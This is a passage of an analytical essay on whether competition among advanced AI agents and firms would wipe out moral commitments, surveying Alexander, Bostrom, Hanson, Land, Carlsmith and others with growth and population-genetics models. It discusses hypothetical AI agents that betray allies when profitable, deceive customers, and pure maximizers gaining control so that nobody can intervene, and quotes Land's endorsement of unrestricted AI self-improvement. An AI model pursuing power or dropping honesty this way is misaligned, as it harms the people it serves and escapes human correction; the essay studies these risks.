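*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post on the blog Nintil, relies more on contracts. In one of Alexander's examples, 1,000 fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Every farm's waste costs each farm $1 a month, so they all end up with nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone installs one, everyone earns $700. But a farm that then disconnects its filter earns $999, while the others get $699, and soon nobody uses a filter. Nintil proposes a contract that takes effect only if all 1,000 owners sign, with a court to fine anyone who breaks it. An owner who refuses to sign blocks the contract and so earns nothing instead of $700.

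Nintil concedes that a stubborn owner might demand payment for signing, and that a court would have to decide who had the right to pollute. One reader pointed out that even self-governing fishers, such as those at Port Lameron Harbour, defend their waters against outsiders, which is a form of coercion. The contract also solves only negative-sum competition. A pure maximizer would sign it for the extra $700, but would not sign a contract that made every farm give a tenth of its profits to the poor.

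Nintil's answer to that kind of problem is that people aren't completely selfish, and that Alexander's traps look much less dangerous if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of 100 per cent. If robots took over coffee picking, for instance, buyers who cared about the pickers could pay extra for "Fair Employment" coffee picked by people. This assumes that enough buyers keep caring, which selection might change. The blog concedes that education and, to a lesser extent, science suffer from real traps. It also leaves unsolved the problems of a world of copied human minds and a superintelligence with bad aims.

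Some readers objected to Millidge's talk when it appeared on the forum LessWrong as *when does competition lead to recognisable values*. One doubted that competition leads to human values in particular, since evolution could have given a tool-using social species instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another thought it misleading to call trust and reputation among machines "human values". This reader found it useful that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but did not care about companies in themselves and would regard a world containing only companies as dead.

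A further objection rests on the difference between valuing friendship for its own sake and being friendly to serve some other goal. In the comments on Millidge's talk, one reader described using the same kind of appointment calendar for five years, then dropping it as soon as someone suggested a better one. An agent that treats its allies well out of useful habit can drop that habit just as easily, and will betray them once it notices that it would gain by doing so. Frank's theory partly answers this objection, because partners who can detect such an agent will prefer one that values friendship for its own sake. The answer fails if partners can't tell the two apart, or if the agent that is friendly only out of habit can bind itself by contract just as firmly.

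A reply in defence of the talk concedes that competition doesn't systematically produce goodness, and claims only that it can and that it did in human evolution. It adds that cooperation may be a common outcome but need not include humans or lead to the values that people now think of as good.

### Art, play and costly display

Honesty is useful to a trading partner, but it is less obvious why anyone would reward a competitor for writing poetry. One answer is that poetry and play signal other qualities. A peacock's heavy tail shows that it is healthy, because a sick bird couldn't carry one. Similarly, a firm that keeps an orchestra shows that it has money to spare, which may attract investors. If advanced agents need signals that are hard to fake, some valued activities might survive as advertising.

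Bostrom considers this possible but gives several reasons for doubt. Many of nature's most extravagant displays serve to attract mates, and agents that reproduce by copying themselves have no mates to attract. Cheaper signals may also replace display, since an honest audit report can be as hard to fake as a display such as an orchestra and costs far less. Lenders already give more weight to bank statements than to expensive watches, and future auditors might examine a mind directly.

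Better audits may therefore help some commitments and harm others. They raise q for honesty, which lets an honest agent prove that it deserves trust, but they remove the competitive reason to make music. Display might remain useful where agents distrust every available auditor or refuse inspection.

Even if extravagant display survives, it may have no value in itself. Bostrom cites the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth. Future agents might prove their strength by burning fuel or computing useless numbers. An agent that loves music would then have to spend resources on the useless display as well as on its music.

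### Those who cannot repay

All these mechanisms depend on someone who can reward decency or punish its absence. Millidge lists roughly equal power among the conditions for cooperative values to evolve. He notes that an agent stronger than any one rival may still be weaker than all of them together, so a dominant firm with 30 per cent of the market has reason to behave well if the others can unite against it. A group with no money, votes or weapons adds nothing to such a coalition. One of Millidge's readers observed that people have learned to cooperate with others of similar power, but that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

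Merging would have the same limit. Millidge speculates that AI agents might combine into larger minds, whose values would have to appeal to everyone who joined. A reader suggested that the terms would follow bargaining power instead. If a mind that wants paperclips has 99 per cent of the power and one that wants staples has 1 per cent, both could gain by merging into a mind that weights paperclips at 99 per cent and staples at 1 per cent. Even a weak agent would keep something, but those with no bargaining power would get no weight unless a member cared about them.

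The powerless can still benefit from other agents' concern. Although the honest firm's digital workers can't change employers, customers may refuse to deal with a firm that mistreats its workers. But if those customers pay higher prices to cover the welfare budget, they have less to invest than customers who don't care. This moves the handicap from the firm to its customers, so moral agents as a group still bear it.

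Care for the powerless might also serve as evidence of good character. An employer who treats people well when they can't retaliate shows some restraint that doesn't depend on fear of punishment, and a business partner could reasonably find this reassuring. The evidence is useful as long as kindness and honesty come from the same source, as they may in people who feel guilty about harming anyone. Engineers might be able to separate the two in an AI agent. An auditor could then certify that an agent never cheats its business partners and is indifferent to everyone else, and those partners would have no commercial reason to object.

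Commitments to truthfulness, promises and fair dealing therefore have a good chance of paying for themselves among agents that can inspect, leave or punish one another. If partners can verify the disposition itself, this holds even when a particular lie would never be discovered. A welfare budget pays for itself only to the extent that it improves the workers' output, attracts customers or provides evidence of honesty that an audit can't supply more cheaply. Care for animals, for powerless humans and for digital minds that work equally well when miserable usually meets none of these conditions. Consciousness doesn't meet them either if an unconscious process can do the same work for less. For such commitments, qb is close to zero and the agent bears almost all of c.

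## Whether a world won by pure maximizers would be bad

Some moral commitments can't be postponed and hinder an agent more than they help it compete, so agents that keep them may lose control of most of the future to agents that don't. Bostrom and Alexander both regard this as a disaster. Others think a world run by the winners would be good enough, or even better than one that protected today's values.

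### Descendants with other values

Hanson, who modelled colonists using up resources as they spread across space, is otherwise fairly relaxed about competition. He is grateful that his wants suit his world well enough for him to satisfy them often. He expects his descendants to keep competing, partly by cooperating, and to change their values when the world changes, as his ancestors did.

His evidence is that competition has not destroyed everything of value so far, despite having had plenty of time to do so. Life on Earth has been shaped by competition for about four billion years, and creatures with brains for at least half a billion. He judges that on average those creatures had lives worth living, and so did the hundred billion or so humans among them.

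Hanson also asks what exactly Alexander wants to preserve. Hardly anyone minds if tastes in clothes change, and competition by itself will preserve the wish to leave descendants. Alexander must care about something in between, and Hanson sees no reason why everyone should care about the same level. Hanson wouldn't find it terrible if people came to communicate mostly by text and their descendants lost interest in music but enjoyed other arts. He certainly wouldn't put an all-powerful AI in charge of the world to prevent it, unless he were quite sure that every alternative was worth almost nothing.

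The music example is persuasive because art of some kind survives and somebody enjoys it. But Hanson also predicts that his descendants will fairly soon, by evolutionary standards, come to value reproduction directly and in the abstract. Such beings are close to pure maximizers, and the change from music lovers to them is much larger than the "modest" drift he says he accepts. They might still enjoy their lives, but history is a poor guide to whether they would, because every brain in it evolved biologically on one planet, and future competitors may have a completely different design.

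In an interview on the ForeCast podcast, *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, Carlsmith gives another reason to distrust the record. He imagines a small fish that creates a bigger fish, which then eats it. The bigger fish must then decide whether to create a still bigger one. It can be glad that the process went far enough to produce it and still have good reason to stop there. That reason is partly selfish, and Hanson could answer that the third fish's life counts too, but his answer works only if that life is good for the fish living it.

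### Land's will to think

The philosopher Nick Land welcomes what Hanson merely accepts. He set out his view in his blog *Xenosystems*, which is largely about neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement. In *book review xenosystems* (2024), the former AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor quotes and examines the main posts. Land calls himself a Social Darwinist and holds that "everything of value has been built in Hell". He thinks selection made every complex thing people value by killing off nearly everything else, and that whatever escapes selection degenerates.

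Land rejects the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He thinks the only real purposes are aims that nearly every capable AI would find useful, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, which most writers on AI treat as means to some further end. His reason is that nature has only ever produced final aims by exaggerating useful ones. He considers the self-improvement of intelligence the most important of these purposes, and expects an AI that pursues it without restriction to defeat any AI that serves an outside goal. He accepts that this would be frightening if it doomed humanity, but says that wouldn't make his claim false.

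Land's main argument uses a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the usual version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he can foresee the killings and opposes them now. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. If Gandhi refuses, he protects his present values from better thinking, and if he gives reasons for refusing, he is already relying on thought to settle the matter. Land concludes that no value can have authority over thought.

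Taylor finds this effective against the simple idea that intelligence should serve whatever values people already have. People must think about their values, and often revise them, before they can apply them clearly to the actual universe. But even if thought is the only way to find out what is valuable, things other than thought can also be valuable. A doctor has to look at a patient to examine them, and the purpose of the examination is still the patient's health. Similarly, Gandhi might take Land's pill because he hopes to learn how to prevent more suffering.

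Land's ideal may not survive competition either. An agent that thinks for the sake of thinking will sometimes devote processors to questions whose answers bring it no power. Like any other commitment that uses up resources, this will make it grow more slowly than a pure maximizer that thinks only when doing so helps it grow.

### A rich society with nobody in it

Bostrom imagines an "uninhabited society" full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything alive today, but with no beings whose welfare counts morally. Nobody would benefit from its wealth and technology, however immense.

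For him, the catastrophe would be that none of the machines was conscious. He doesn't object to machines as such, since he sees no basic moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. He supports this with two examples. A multinational company is in some ways more complex than any of its employees, but most people value it only for what it does for someone, and would close it without regret if it did nothing for anyone. Similarly, a surgeon who removes a diseased part of a patient's brain doesn't wrong that part.

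These examples won't persuade someone like Land, who values intelligence whether or not anyone experiences anything. They are a more serious problem for Hanson. He defends competition by pointing to lives worth living, and an uninhabited society contains no such lives.

Bostrom also rejects the idea that fitter agents deserve the world's resources. He suspects that few people would defend it openly but that many half believe it, perhaps out of respect for the natural order. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that outcome still wouldn't be good. Fitness also depends on circumstances. A vaccine would make the same plague unfit without changing its moral worth. Similarly, Bostrom notes that a society's laws and institutions partly determine which of its members count as fit.

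The plague example shows that winning does not make the winners good. They might still be good, depending on what kinds of minds win and what their existence is like.

### Whether the workers would enjoy it

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers an economy whose workers are emulations, or uploaded human minds, that work as hard as they can all the time. He warns against judging this life by how much most people would hate it, because the workers' owners could adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. If those owners want only the highest return on their investment, the workers will feel whatever makes them most productive.

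Nobody knows which feelings those would be. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, which might suggest that moderate happiness is useful. But it was useful to hunter-gatherers on the African savanna, perhaps mainly as a signal. A cheerful person seems healthy and well liked, which may have made others want to befriend them. If this is why people tend to be cheerful, an employer who can inspect a worker's performance directly has no reason to pay for cheerfulness.

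Joy might also use up energy or encourage flights of fancy that most employers don't want. The most productive worker could be an anxious one who thinks only about avoiding mistakes. Bostrom compares the worst case to running on a steep treadmill for 49 years, with death as the next break. In the best case, workers do most jobs best when they are joyful and eager, and they live without illness in virtual palaces, which cost almost nothing to provide. He doesn't claim that either case is likely.

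A pure maximizer would make a trillion workers miserable if that raised output by even a thousandth of a per cent. A moral agent could refuse, and such a small handicap would hardly reduce its share. The workers' happiness might therefore disappear from every firm that a maximizer owns, even if protecting it would barely reduce output.

There may also be no feelings to adjust. Bostrom suggests that pleasure and pain may not be the best way to motivate an advanced artificial agent. An explicit measure of how well it is doing might work better, without anything that corresponds to enjoyment. Emulations that modified themselves to compete might also stop being conscious, like the mindless outsourcers.

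### What else might come with power

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith asks which good things would exist in a world under constant selection for power. He is most confident about intelligence and knowledge. A successful maximizer has to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit other maximizers, so it would keep learning. This makes it different from the mindless grey goo people picture spreading across space, and from locusts, which are short-sighted, or a cancer, which dies with its host.

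An audience member objected that a superintelligence might release a stupid but fast-spreading blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith accepted that this was possible, though he thought it plausible that intelligence would eventually win if there was enough competition. He doesn't find intelligence very comforting in itself, because a universe full of complex machinery may contain nothing better than the machinery.

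Carlsmith leaves open whether maximizers would be conscious. Consciousness may be fragile, so that designers could easily remove it without making a mind work less well. Or it may come with any mind that models the world and itself and can examine its own states. Maximizers need those abilities, so in that case their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. Whether this would be good depends on what the minds experience. Maximizers would still want things, and pleasure might accompany getting what one wants, but Carlsmith thinks the hope for pleasure is harder to defend than the hope for consciousness.

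Carlsmith has doubts about beauty too. Some people equate beauty with good function, citing the gazelle, but he replies that missiles function well and aren't particularly beautiful. On love and friendship, he thinks competition may reward some cooperation, but not kindness to the weak. He is more hopeful about variety. Rivals that keep adapting to one another might produce something like an ecosystem, which would at least be less monotonous than a universe full of paperclips.

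These doubts rest on a general argument about correlation. Two qualities that go together in most existing agents may stop doing so when selection pushes one of them to an extreme. Tall people tend to be heavier, but selecting only for height for a thousand generations wouldn't necessarily produce the heaviest possible people. Power and goodness may likewise go together today, but they would stay together under unlimited selection for power only if the most powerful agents couldn't do without goodness.

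Someone else in the audience suggested that AI would develop in markets, where competition gives people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve those who can pay. If the richest agents are unconscious and want staples or paperclips, they may benefit greatly from trading with each other, but a person who thinks only conscious beings matter will see no good in it. Someone who thinks it good to satisfy any agent's preferences, conscious or not, could welcome such an economy. But that view gives less support to a defender of pure maximizers, because the maximizers all want the same resources and most of them won't get what they want.

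Carlsmith concludes that a world of maximizers might be all right. He compares it to wild nature, which some people admire and others find appalling, and adds that the maximizers would still have wars. But he also finds it plausible that such a world would be extremely bad, which he considers reason enough not to allow unlimited competition. Bostrom makes a similar point about the emulations. Since nobody can tell in advance how they would feel, keeping someone able to intervene if things went wrong would be very valuable. Nobody who wants to intervene will be able to once pure maximizers own everything.

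Carlsmith's argument does not commit him to preserving present values. He told ForeCast that current morality is incoherent, that he expects and wants it to change deeply, and that a civilisation which shut out all competition might stagnate. He and Hanson therefore agree that descendants should be free to hold different values, but disagree about whether to rely on selection for power to determine those values.

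### What winning shows about moral truth

Perhaps the winners' values would be correct, however strange they look now, and their winning would be evidence of this. To test the idea, suppose that three firms start with equal capital. The first spends a tenth of its surplus on its digital workers because it believes they can suffer, and it is right. The second spends the same share on the comfort of its office chairs because it believes chairs can suffer. The third reinvests everything. By the author's arithmetic, after the third firm's capital has doubled 44 times, the other two each hold about 4 per cent of the total, so the first firm gains no competitive advantage from being right.

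The rule for updating probabilities makes the point exactly. Let T be the claim that a moral belief is true, and L the observation that those who act on it lose. Then

P(T | L) = P(T) × P(L | T) / P(L)

If acting on a true belief handicaps an agent exactly as much as acting on a false one, P(L | T) equals P(L), so the loss does not change the probability of T.

In Blume and Easley's markets, a trader who misjudges the odds of a coin toss loses money because repeated tosses settle the bets, but no event settles a bet on whether cruelty is wrong. A false moral belief can even be profitable. A firm whose managers think all leisure is sinful may save more and grow faster than one whose managers have a sounder view. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to agree about what is good, suggests that altruists may be among the patient savers who come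 to own most of the world's wealth. A patient egoist or fanatic would do just as well.

The same essay questions whether the moral changes of the last few centuries show that better values tend to win. Most people today regard the large loss of support for slavery and the large gain in support for democracy as progress, but they learned their values from the process they are judging. Liberal values may have spread through one lucky wave of change, or because they suited industrial economies, or because trading partners have reasons to conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. The pressure could have worked equally well against a morally right practice.

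If liberal values won because industrial economies favoured them, they may lose that advantage when human labour no longer has economic value. Groups that suffered discrimination also advanced their cause through protests and strikes, which some victims can't organise. Chickens, for example, can't object to being slaughtered, but that is no evidence that it is acceptable for humans to slaughter about 200 million of them a day.

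Winning would be evidence of goodness under one kind of moral theory, which defines being good as being able to survive and spread. That definition would also make a plague that killed every mammal good, which few people attracted to the theory would accept.

### Knowing what is right without doing it

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist might therefore expect a better outcome, because the winners will have to be extremely intelligent and so will discover moral truths just as they discover mathematical ones.

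But superintelligences may not act on what they know about morality. Forethought considers two views of how moral beliefs affect behaviour. Externalists hold that a person can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. If they are right, every superintelligence might discover the moral truth and behave as before. Internalists hold that a moral belief always brings some motivation to act on it. In that case, an agent that likes its present plans has a reason not to find out what morality requires. Forethought expects that the moral truth, if there is one, would strike most people as strange or even alien, so the temptation to avoid it could be strong.

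Competition makes both problems worse. Carlsmith told ForeCast that even if superintelligent agents knew the moral truth and felt some pull towards it, selection would favour those that felt it less. He imagines a branch of mathematics in which mistakes make an agent more powerful. Selection for general intelligence would tend to produce agents that get mathematics right, but stronger selection for power could produce agents that are brilliant at mathematics except in that branch. Others might know the right answers but be too weak-willed to use them.

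The growth model shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that every agent knows the moral truth, which requires them to spend 30 per cent of their surplus on others. Agents that obey start with 99 per cent of all resources, and agents that give nothing hold the rest. The author calculates that after 44 doublings the obedient agents hold about 1 per cent, or about 82 per cent if morality requires only 10 per cent of the surplus. The more morality requires, the faster the obedient agents' share shrinks.

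This also weakens Land's claim that an agent that thinks without restriction will defeat one that doesn't. If thinking freely leads an agent to moral conclusions that handicap it, a rival that thinks freely about everything except ethics will have the advantage.

A realist can still hope that competition will end before it destroys the motivation to do good. ForeCast's interviewer suggested that a victor that owned every star could relax and reflect on what is good. Carlsmith agreed that this might work if selection hadn't gone too far. But he pointed out that the victor would still have to govern a civilisation, and selection could continue among its parts.

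Wealth might help such a victor be generous. People's selfish wants are often easier to satisfy than their altruistic ones, so an agent that owns galaxies might spend most of them on others even if it cares about others only a little. Forethought takes this argument seriously but notes that today's billionaires offer weak evidence against it. They own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and they give away roughly $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. Selfish wants can also grow with wealth, as when two rivals each want the larger monument. And a pure maximizer only wants more, so it never reaches a point where its own wants are satisfied and it can turn to those of others.

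Those who reject moral realism can't say that the maximizers have overlooked a moral fact. These anti-realists have even less reason to expect agreement, since agents that start with different values and reflect in different ways may reach very different conclusions without making any mistake. But they can still care what happens. A person who wants the future to contain happy, conscious lives has the same reason to oppose an uninhabited universe whether or not anything outside human minds makes that wish correct.

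## How slack and the intensity of competition decide what survives

Pure maximizers can take over only if competition is harsh enough that the handicap of keeping a commitment makes an agent lose. An agent can keep a commitment that is always a net disadvantage if it has slack, meaning resources or freedom of action beyond what it needs to survive against its competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who brought the term into this debate, defined slack as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. *another look at slack*, an essay defending that definition, explains that a constraint can exist without binding. For example, a law against sleeping under bridges applies to the rich too, but it doesn't change what they do because they have houses.

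According to the essay, an agent can gain slack when a constraint disappears, when it gains resources that cushion it against the constraint, or when it finds a way around the constraint. Extra resources help only if they ease the constraint that binds most tightly. The honest accounting firm may have plenty of cash and still have no slack if nobody will sell it processors.

Removing a constraint can also reduce slack. Suppose digital workers slow down unless they rest for two hours a day. Every firm lets them rest, and no firm loses by it. If an engineer then removes the need for rest, a firm that still gives its workers two hours off gets a twelfth less work from each than its rivals do.

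Slack belongs to a particular agent, while competition intensity belongs to the contest. It measures how strongly a small difference in efficiency changes an agent's chance of surviving or growing. Evolutionary game theorists often express it with a number w between 0 and 1:

fitness = 1 − w + w × payoff

Payoff is what an agent earns in the contest, and fitness is the rate at which it multiplies. The intensity of competition, w, sets how much payoff affects fitness. When w is 0, all agents multiply equally fast whatever they earn, and when w is 1, only earnings matter. Suppose a maximizer's payoff is 1 and a moral agent's is 0.9. The moral agents' share falls from half the population to a tenth after about 21 generations when w is 1, 220 when w is 0.1, and 2,200 when w is 0.01. Weak competition gives moral agents much more time, but their share still shrinks toward zero if the contest never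 ends.

### Breaking even and growing fastest

The formula penalises every shortfall in an agent's earnings, but real markets may penalise them less. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms survive by making a profit, even if it isn't the largest possible one. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving. They didn't need to choose it wisely, and they can stop to admire the view and still get through.

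How much an agent must earn to survive depends on its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race, where the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. A market full of generous firms can therefore stay generous until a more serious competitor arrives. Econlib's short biography, *Armen A. Alchian*, interprets his argument more harshly, saying that the surviving companies are those whose managers came close to maximizing profits, by luck or by design. This is true when some competitors come close to the maximum and set the standard for the rest, but otherwise the survivors may fall far short of it.

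Suppose the honest firm's rivals spend 100 to prepare a set of accounts, and competition among them keeps the price at 100. The honest firm has better software and spends 88. It can put the remaining 12 into its workers' welfare and still break even. Then its rivals copy the software and cut their cost to 91, and the price falls to 91. The honest firm now has a margin of 3. If it keeps spending 12 on welfare, it loses 9 on every set of accounts, so it must either close or cut its welfare budget by three quarters.

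Even the original margin of 12 gives slack only against less efficient firms. Suppose a new competitor enters while the price is still 100, with the same cost of 88 but no spending on welfare. If both firms start with equal capital, turn it over once a year and reinvest what they have left, the newcomer grows by 13.6 per cent a year. An honest firm that spends 6 on welfare and reinvests the other 6 grows by 6.8 per cent. After ten years, the honest firm holds 35 per cent of their combined capital, although it has made a profit every year.

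The honest firm's position may then get worse as the two efficient firms compete to grow and push out the less efficient firms, which had kept the price at 100. If the price falls to 88, the honest firm has no slack left and can't spend anything on welfare without making a loss.

The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian hadn't explained how profitable habits last and spread. If a firm succeeds by accident, its rivals don't know what to imitate, and its own staff may not know what to preserve. This objection has less force for AI agents, because an operator can copy a profitable agent whole without knowing which of its habits make it profitable. Habits that don't add to profit get copied too, including some moral ones, as long as the agent that has them is the most profitable one available.

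### When luck outweighs a handicap

Alchian also argued that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to bold and lucky people instead of careful ones. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians form pairs and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs will still be playing after a thousand years. An honest company that has lasted a century is therefore weak evidence that honesty helps companies survive, unless one also knows how many honest companies have failed.

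Luck matters most when there are few competitors. In a standard model from population genetics, one agent at a time makes a copy of itself, which replaces an agent picked at random. Fitter agents are more likely to be the ones that copy themselves. If half of N agents are moral and have fitness r compared with 1 for the maximizers, the chance that moral agents eventually replace all the maximizers is

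1 / (1 + r^(−N/2))

The author's arithmetic gives these chances for two sizes of handicap:

| Number of agents | Handicap of 1% | Handicap of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 37% |
| 100 | 38% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

As a rule of thumb, luck outweighs any difference in fitness smaller than about one divided by the effective population size, which is roughly the number of competitors whose fortunes vary independently. If a company runs a million copies of one agent and keeps or scraps them all together, the copies count as one competitor.

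A small handicap is less dangerous to a few large agents than to many small copies. Among ten giant AI companies, a handicap of 1 per cent matters less than a lawsuit, a lucky discovery or a fire at a chip factory. But if one of those companies lets thousands of its agents compete for processors, the same handicap can eliminate every agent that has it.

Operators can also reduce the role of luck by measuring performance. Distinguishing an agent that completes 50 per cent of its tasks from one that completes 49 per cent takes about 40,000 trials of each by the usual statistical standards. A company that handles a million such tasks a day could collect both sets in about two hours. If the weaker agent fails more often because it refuses to mislead customers, the company may discard it without learning why it did worse.

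When there are few competitors, a small cost is less likely to decide the result, but chance doesn't favour moral agents. Even with no handicap, a group of ten agents has an even chance of ending up all maximizers.

### Brakes on Alexander's trap

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander describes several things other than coordination that keep competitors from sacrificing everything they value. One is a surplus of resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, until others arrive and multiply.

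Physical limits are another brake. A slave owner who denies his slaves food and sleep soon gets less work from them, so even an owner who cares only about profit has to allow them some of both. Such limits would protect digital workers only from treatment that makes them less productive, so an owner who cared only about profit would have no reason to let them rest if they never tired.

Alexander also points out that many contests reward competitors for serving human values, since companies have to please customers and politicians have to please voters. Competition can then be fierce without doing much damage, because firms compete to provide what people want. This protection fails if the richest customers are pure maximizers, or if deceiving customers is cheaper than pleasing them.

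### Slack that later pays for itself

In *Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander later argued that competitors can become stronger when competition is weaker. He imagines a planet of eyeless animals, where an eye needs three parts that must evolve in order. Each part makes an animal need 1 per cent more food, and none is useful without the other two. Under perfect competition, an animal with only the first part always dies. Under weaker competition, it may survive long enough to have a descendant with the second part, and eventually one with all three, which can see.

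In the population model above, the first part of an eye has about a six in 1,000 chance of spreading from a single animal to a whole population of 100, and about a four in ten million chance in a population of 1,000. This is why Alexander mentions small islands and isolated mountain valleys as places where an eye might get started. He thinks some competition is still needed, since a new eye spreads through the species only if animals that can see do better than animals that can't.

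Some moral commitments may become profitable only once several things are in place together. To profit from honesty, the accounting firm may need an auditor that can inspect its AI managers, customers who understand the audit, and insurers that charge audited firms less. Until it has all three, the firm loses money on the audit. It can wait for them with a margin of 12, but with a margin of 3 it may have to stop paying the auditor just before the arrangement becomes profitable.

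Investors can also provide this kind of slack. An inventor with $10 has to find work tomorrow, but one with $10 million and ten years might build a fusion reactor. *Studies On Slack* compares the stock market to a time machine that sends future profits back to the people who need them now. Investors who want a return would pay for the audit on these terms, but not for a welfare budget that never earns anything.

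Distance from rivals helps too. In Alexander's example of a strategy game, Rome and China are neighbours and the Aztecs have a continent to themselves. The Aztecs can choose to be 10 per cent weaker next turn to be twice as strong ten turns later. Rome and China probably can't, because whichever weakens itself first is likely to be conquered.

Alexander's real cases are harder to interpret. He credits the freedom of monopolies with much of the success of Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, and of Xerox's research centre, which invented the laser printer. But a monopoly also employs a large share of the researchers in its field, so it would produce many inventions even if slack contributed nothing. He adds that Xerox wasn't the first to bring the personal computer to market, and that monopolies can stagnate.

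One reader of the essay objected that the main obstacle to evolving an eye is finding the right combination of genetic changes, rather than the burden of the first two parts. Every gene can change in many ways, and nearly all combinations of changes are useless. If the early parts don't point evolution towards an eye, random changes will never assemble one, however much slack there is. Millidge makes a similar complaint about values. He thinks slack mostly leads to random drift, which makes agents less fit and produces strange things that people don't value either.

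Millidge's point is a good reason not to expect slack to create moral commitments, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that slack helps agents keep commitments they already have. The honest firm spends on its workers by choice rather than through drift, and slack lets it continue. The objection matters more over many generations of successors, because an agent under no pressure to perform may also be under no pressure to check that its successors share its values.

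### Slack inside groups

No animal on the eyeless planet can weaken competition by relaxing on its own, so *Studies On Slack* treats slack as a problem of group selection, in which a trait harms the individuals that have it but helps their group. Alexander gives the example of a planet where rare solar flares kill every animal without a magnetic shield. A shield makes an animal need 1 per cent more food, so unshielded animals gradually take over between flares, and the next flare kills nearly the whole population.

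Whether shields survive depends on how often flares come. Suppose one animal in a million is unshielded after a flare, and shields lower fitness by 1 per cent. If the next flare comes after 100 generations, fewer than three in a million are unshielded when it arrives. After about 2,750 generations without a flare, only one in a million still has a shield. Similarly, a crisis that ruins dishonest firms protects honesty only if it comes before the honest firms have almost disappeared.

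Groups can solve this problem if they enforce rules on their members and compete with other groups. Alexander's examples include the body, which destroys many cells before they become cancerous, and companies that fire employees who don't work. If a group does better when its members have some slack, competition between groups can spread rules that provide it. He suggests that universities give researchers tenure partly for this reason, since someone who must publish every year can't spend ten years on a hard problem.

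A group's slack doesn't always reach its members. An AI company with a large profit margin and little competition may still rank its agents every day and delete the slowest tenth, so the agents face intense competition with each other.

The biologist Michael Wade tested selection between groups of flour beetles in an experiment published in 1976, selecting some populations for low numbers of adults. Alexander reports that these beetles responded by eating one another's young instead of having fewer. Wade reported that cannibalism rose in some of the low-number populations, but that selection produced restraint in others, where the beetles took longer to mature or produced fewer young.

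The experiment is also limited as evidence about markets, because Wade decided what counted as success and his beetles lived in separate, inbred populations, which made it easier for groups to differ. Still, the mixture of results is a useful warning that a regulator who keeps the accounting firms with the fewest complaints may end up with some that treat customers well and others that make it hard to complain.

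### When competition between groups is strong enough

The biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, gives a simple model of selection that works in opposite directions within and between groups. Let x be the fraction of its effort that an individual puts into competing with other members of its group, and y the group's average. The individual's fitness is

(x/y)(1 − y)

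The first factor is its success against other members, which rises with x. The second is the group's success, which falls as the members spend more of their effort on fighting one another. Let r be the fraction of all variation in competitiveness that lies between groups, and s how often groups compete compared with individuals. Selection then favours this level of infighting:

z* = (1 − r) / (1 − r + rs)

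The author's arithmetic gives the fraction of effort that goes into infighting for different values of r and s:

| Variation that lies between groups | Groups compete as often as individuals | A tenth as often | A hundredth as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Competition within groups usually outweighs competition between them because it happens more often. Groups can make up for this if their members are very similar, since an individual gains little from competing against near-copies of itself. A firm staffed by copies of one AI agent might therefore have very little infighting, even if firms rarely fail. A firm that hires agents from many developers would have a harder time avoiding infighting.

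Similarity helps less when agents compete with the whole population instead of their own group. In another version of his model, Steven Frank lets individuals compete with everyone, while infighting still harms their own group. Selection then favours individuals who put half their effort into competition, even if all the members of a group are identical. Copies of an agent that rent themselves out on a world market are closer to this case than copies that work for only one firm.

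Fossils offer some evidence that selection between groups can matter in nature. Maria João Fernandes Martins and colleagues studied 93 species of ostracods, small shelled crustaceans, that lived between 84 and 66 million years ago in what is now Mississippi. They used the shape of male shells to estimate how much males invested in reproduction. Species with the highest male investment were about ten times as likely to go extinct as those with the lowest.

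Peter Turchin, in *For the Good of the Species*, sees this as a clear case of selection working in opposite directions at two levels. Males gain by outdoing other males, but species whose males invest too much in this competition tend to go extinct. He notes that this interpretation does not appear in the study. In a reply to a reader, he concedes that interpreting the result fully would require knowing why male investment varied between species. Perhaps some species lacked the genetic variation to increase it. The study shows only a correlation, so something else about the high-investment species could have made them vulnerable.

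Even if Turchin is right, extinction limited the competition without ending it. Species with heavy male investment kept appearing, and their males kept competing until the species died out. If dishonest AI firms destroyed public trust in all accounting, honest firms in the same market would probably fail with them. Selection between groups protects honesty only if honest and dishonest agents belong to groups that can fail separately.

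It also protects only what helps the group. A firm benefits when its agents don't sabotage each other, and perhaps when they have time to work on hard problems, but it doesn't benefit from a welfare budget that adds nothing to its output.

### Whether the dream time would last

Robin Hanson calls the present a "dream time". For most of history, population growth kept most people near subsistence, and he expects the same of the distant future. People today have far more than they need to survive, so they can keep beliefs and habits that do nothing for their survival or reproduction. If he is right, the survival of moral commitments today is poor evidence of how they would fare once that slack is gone.

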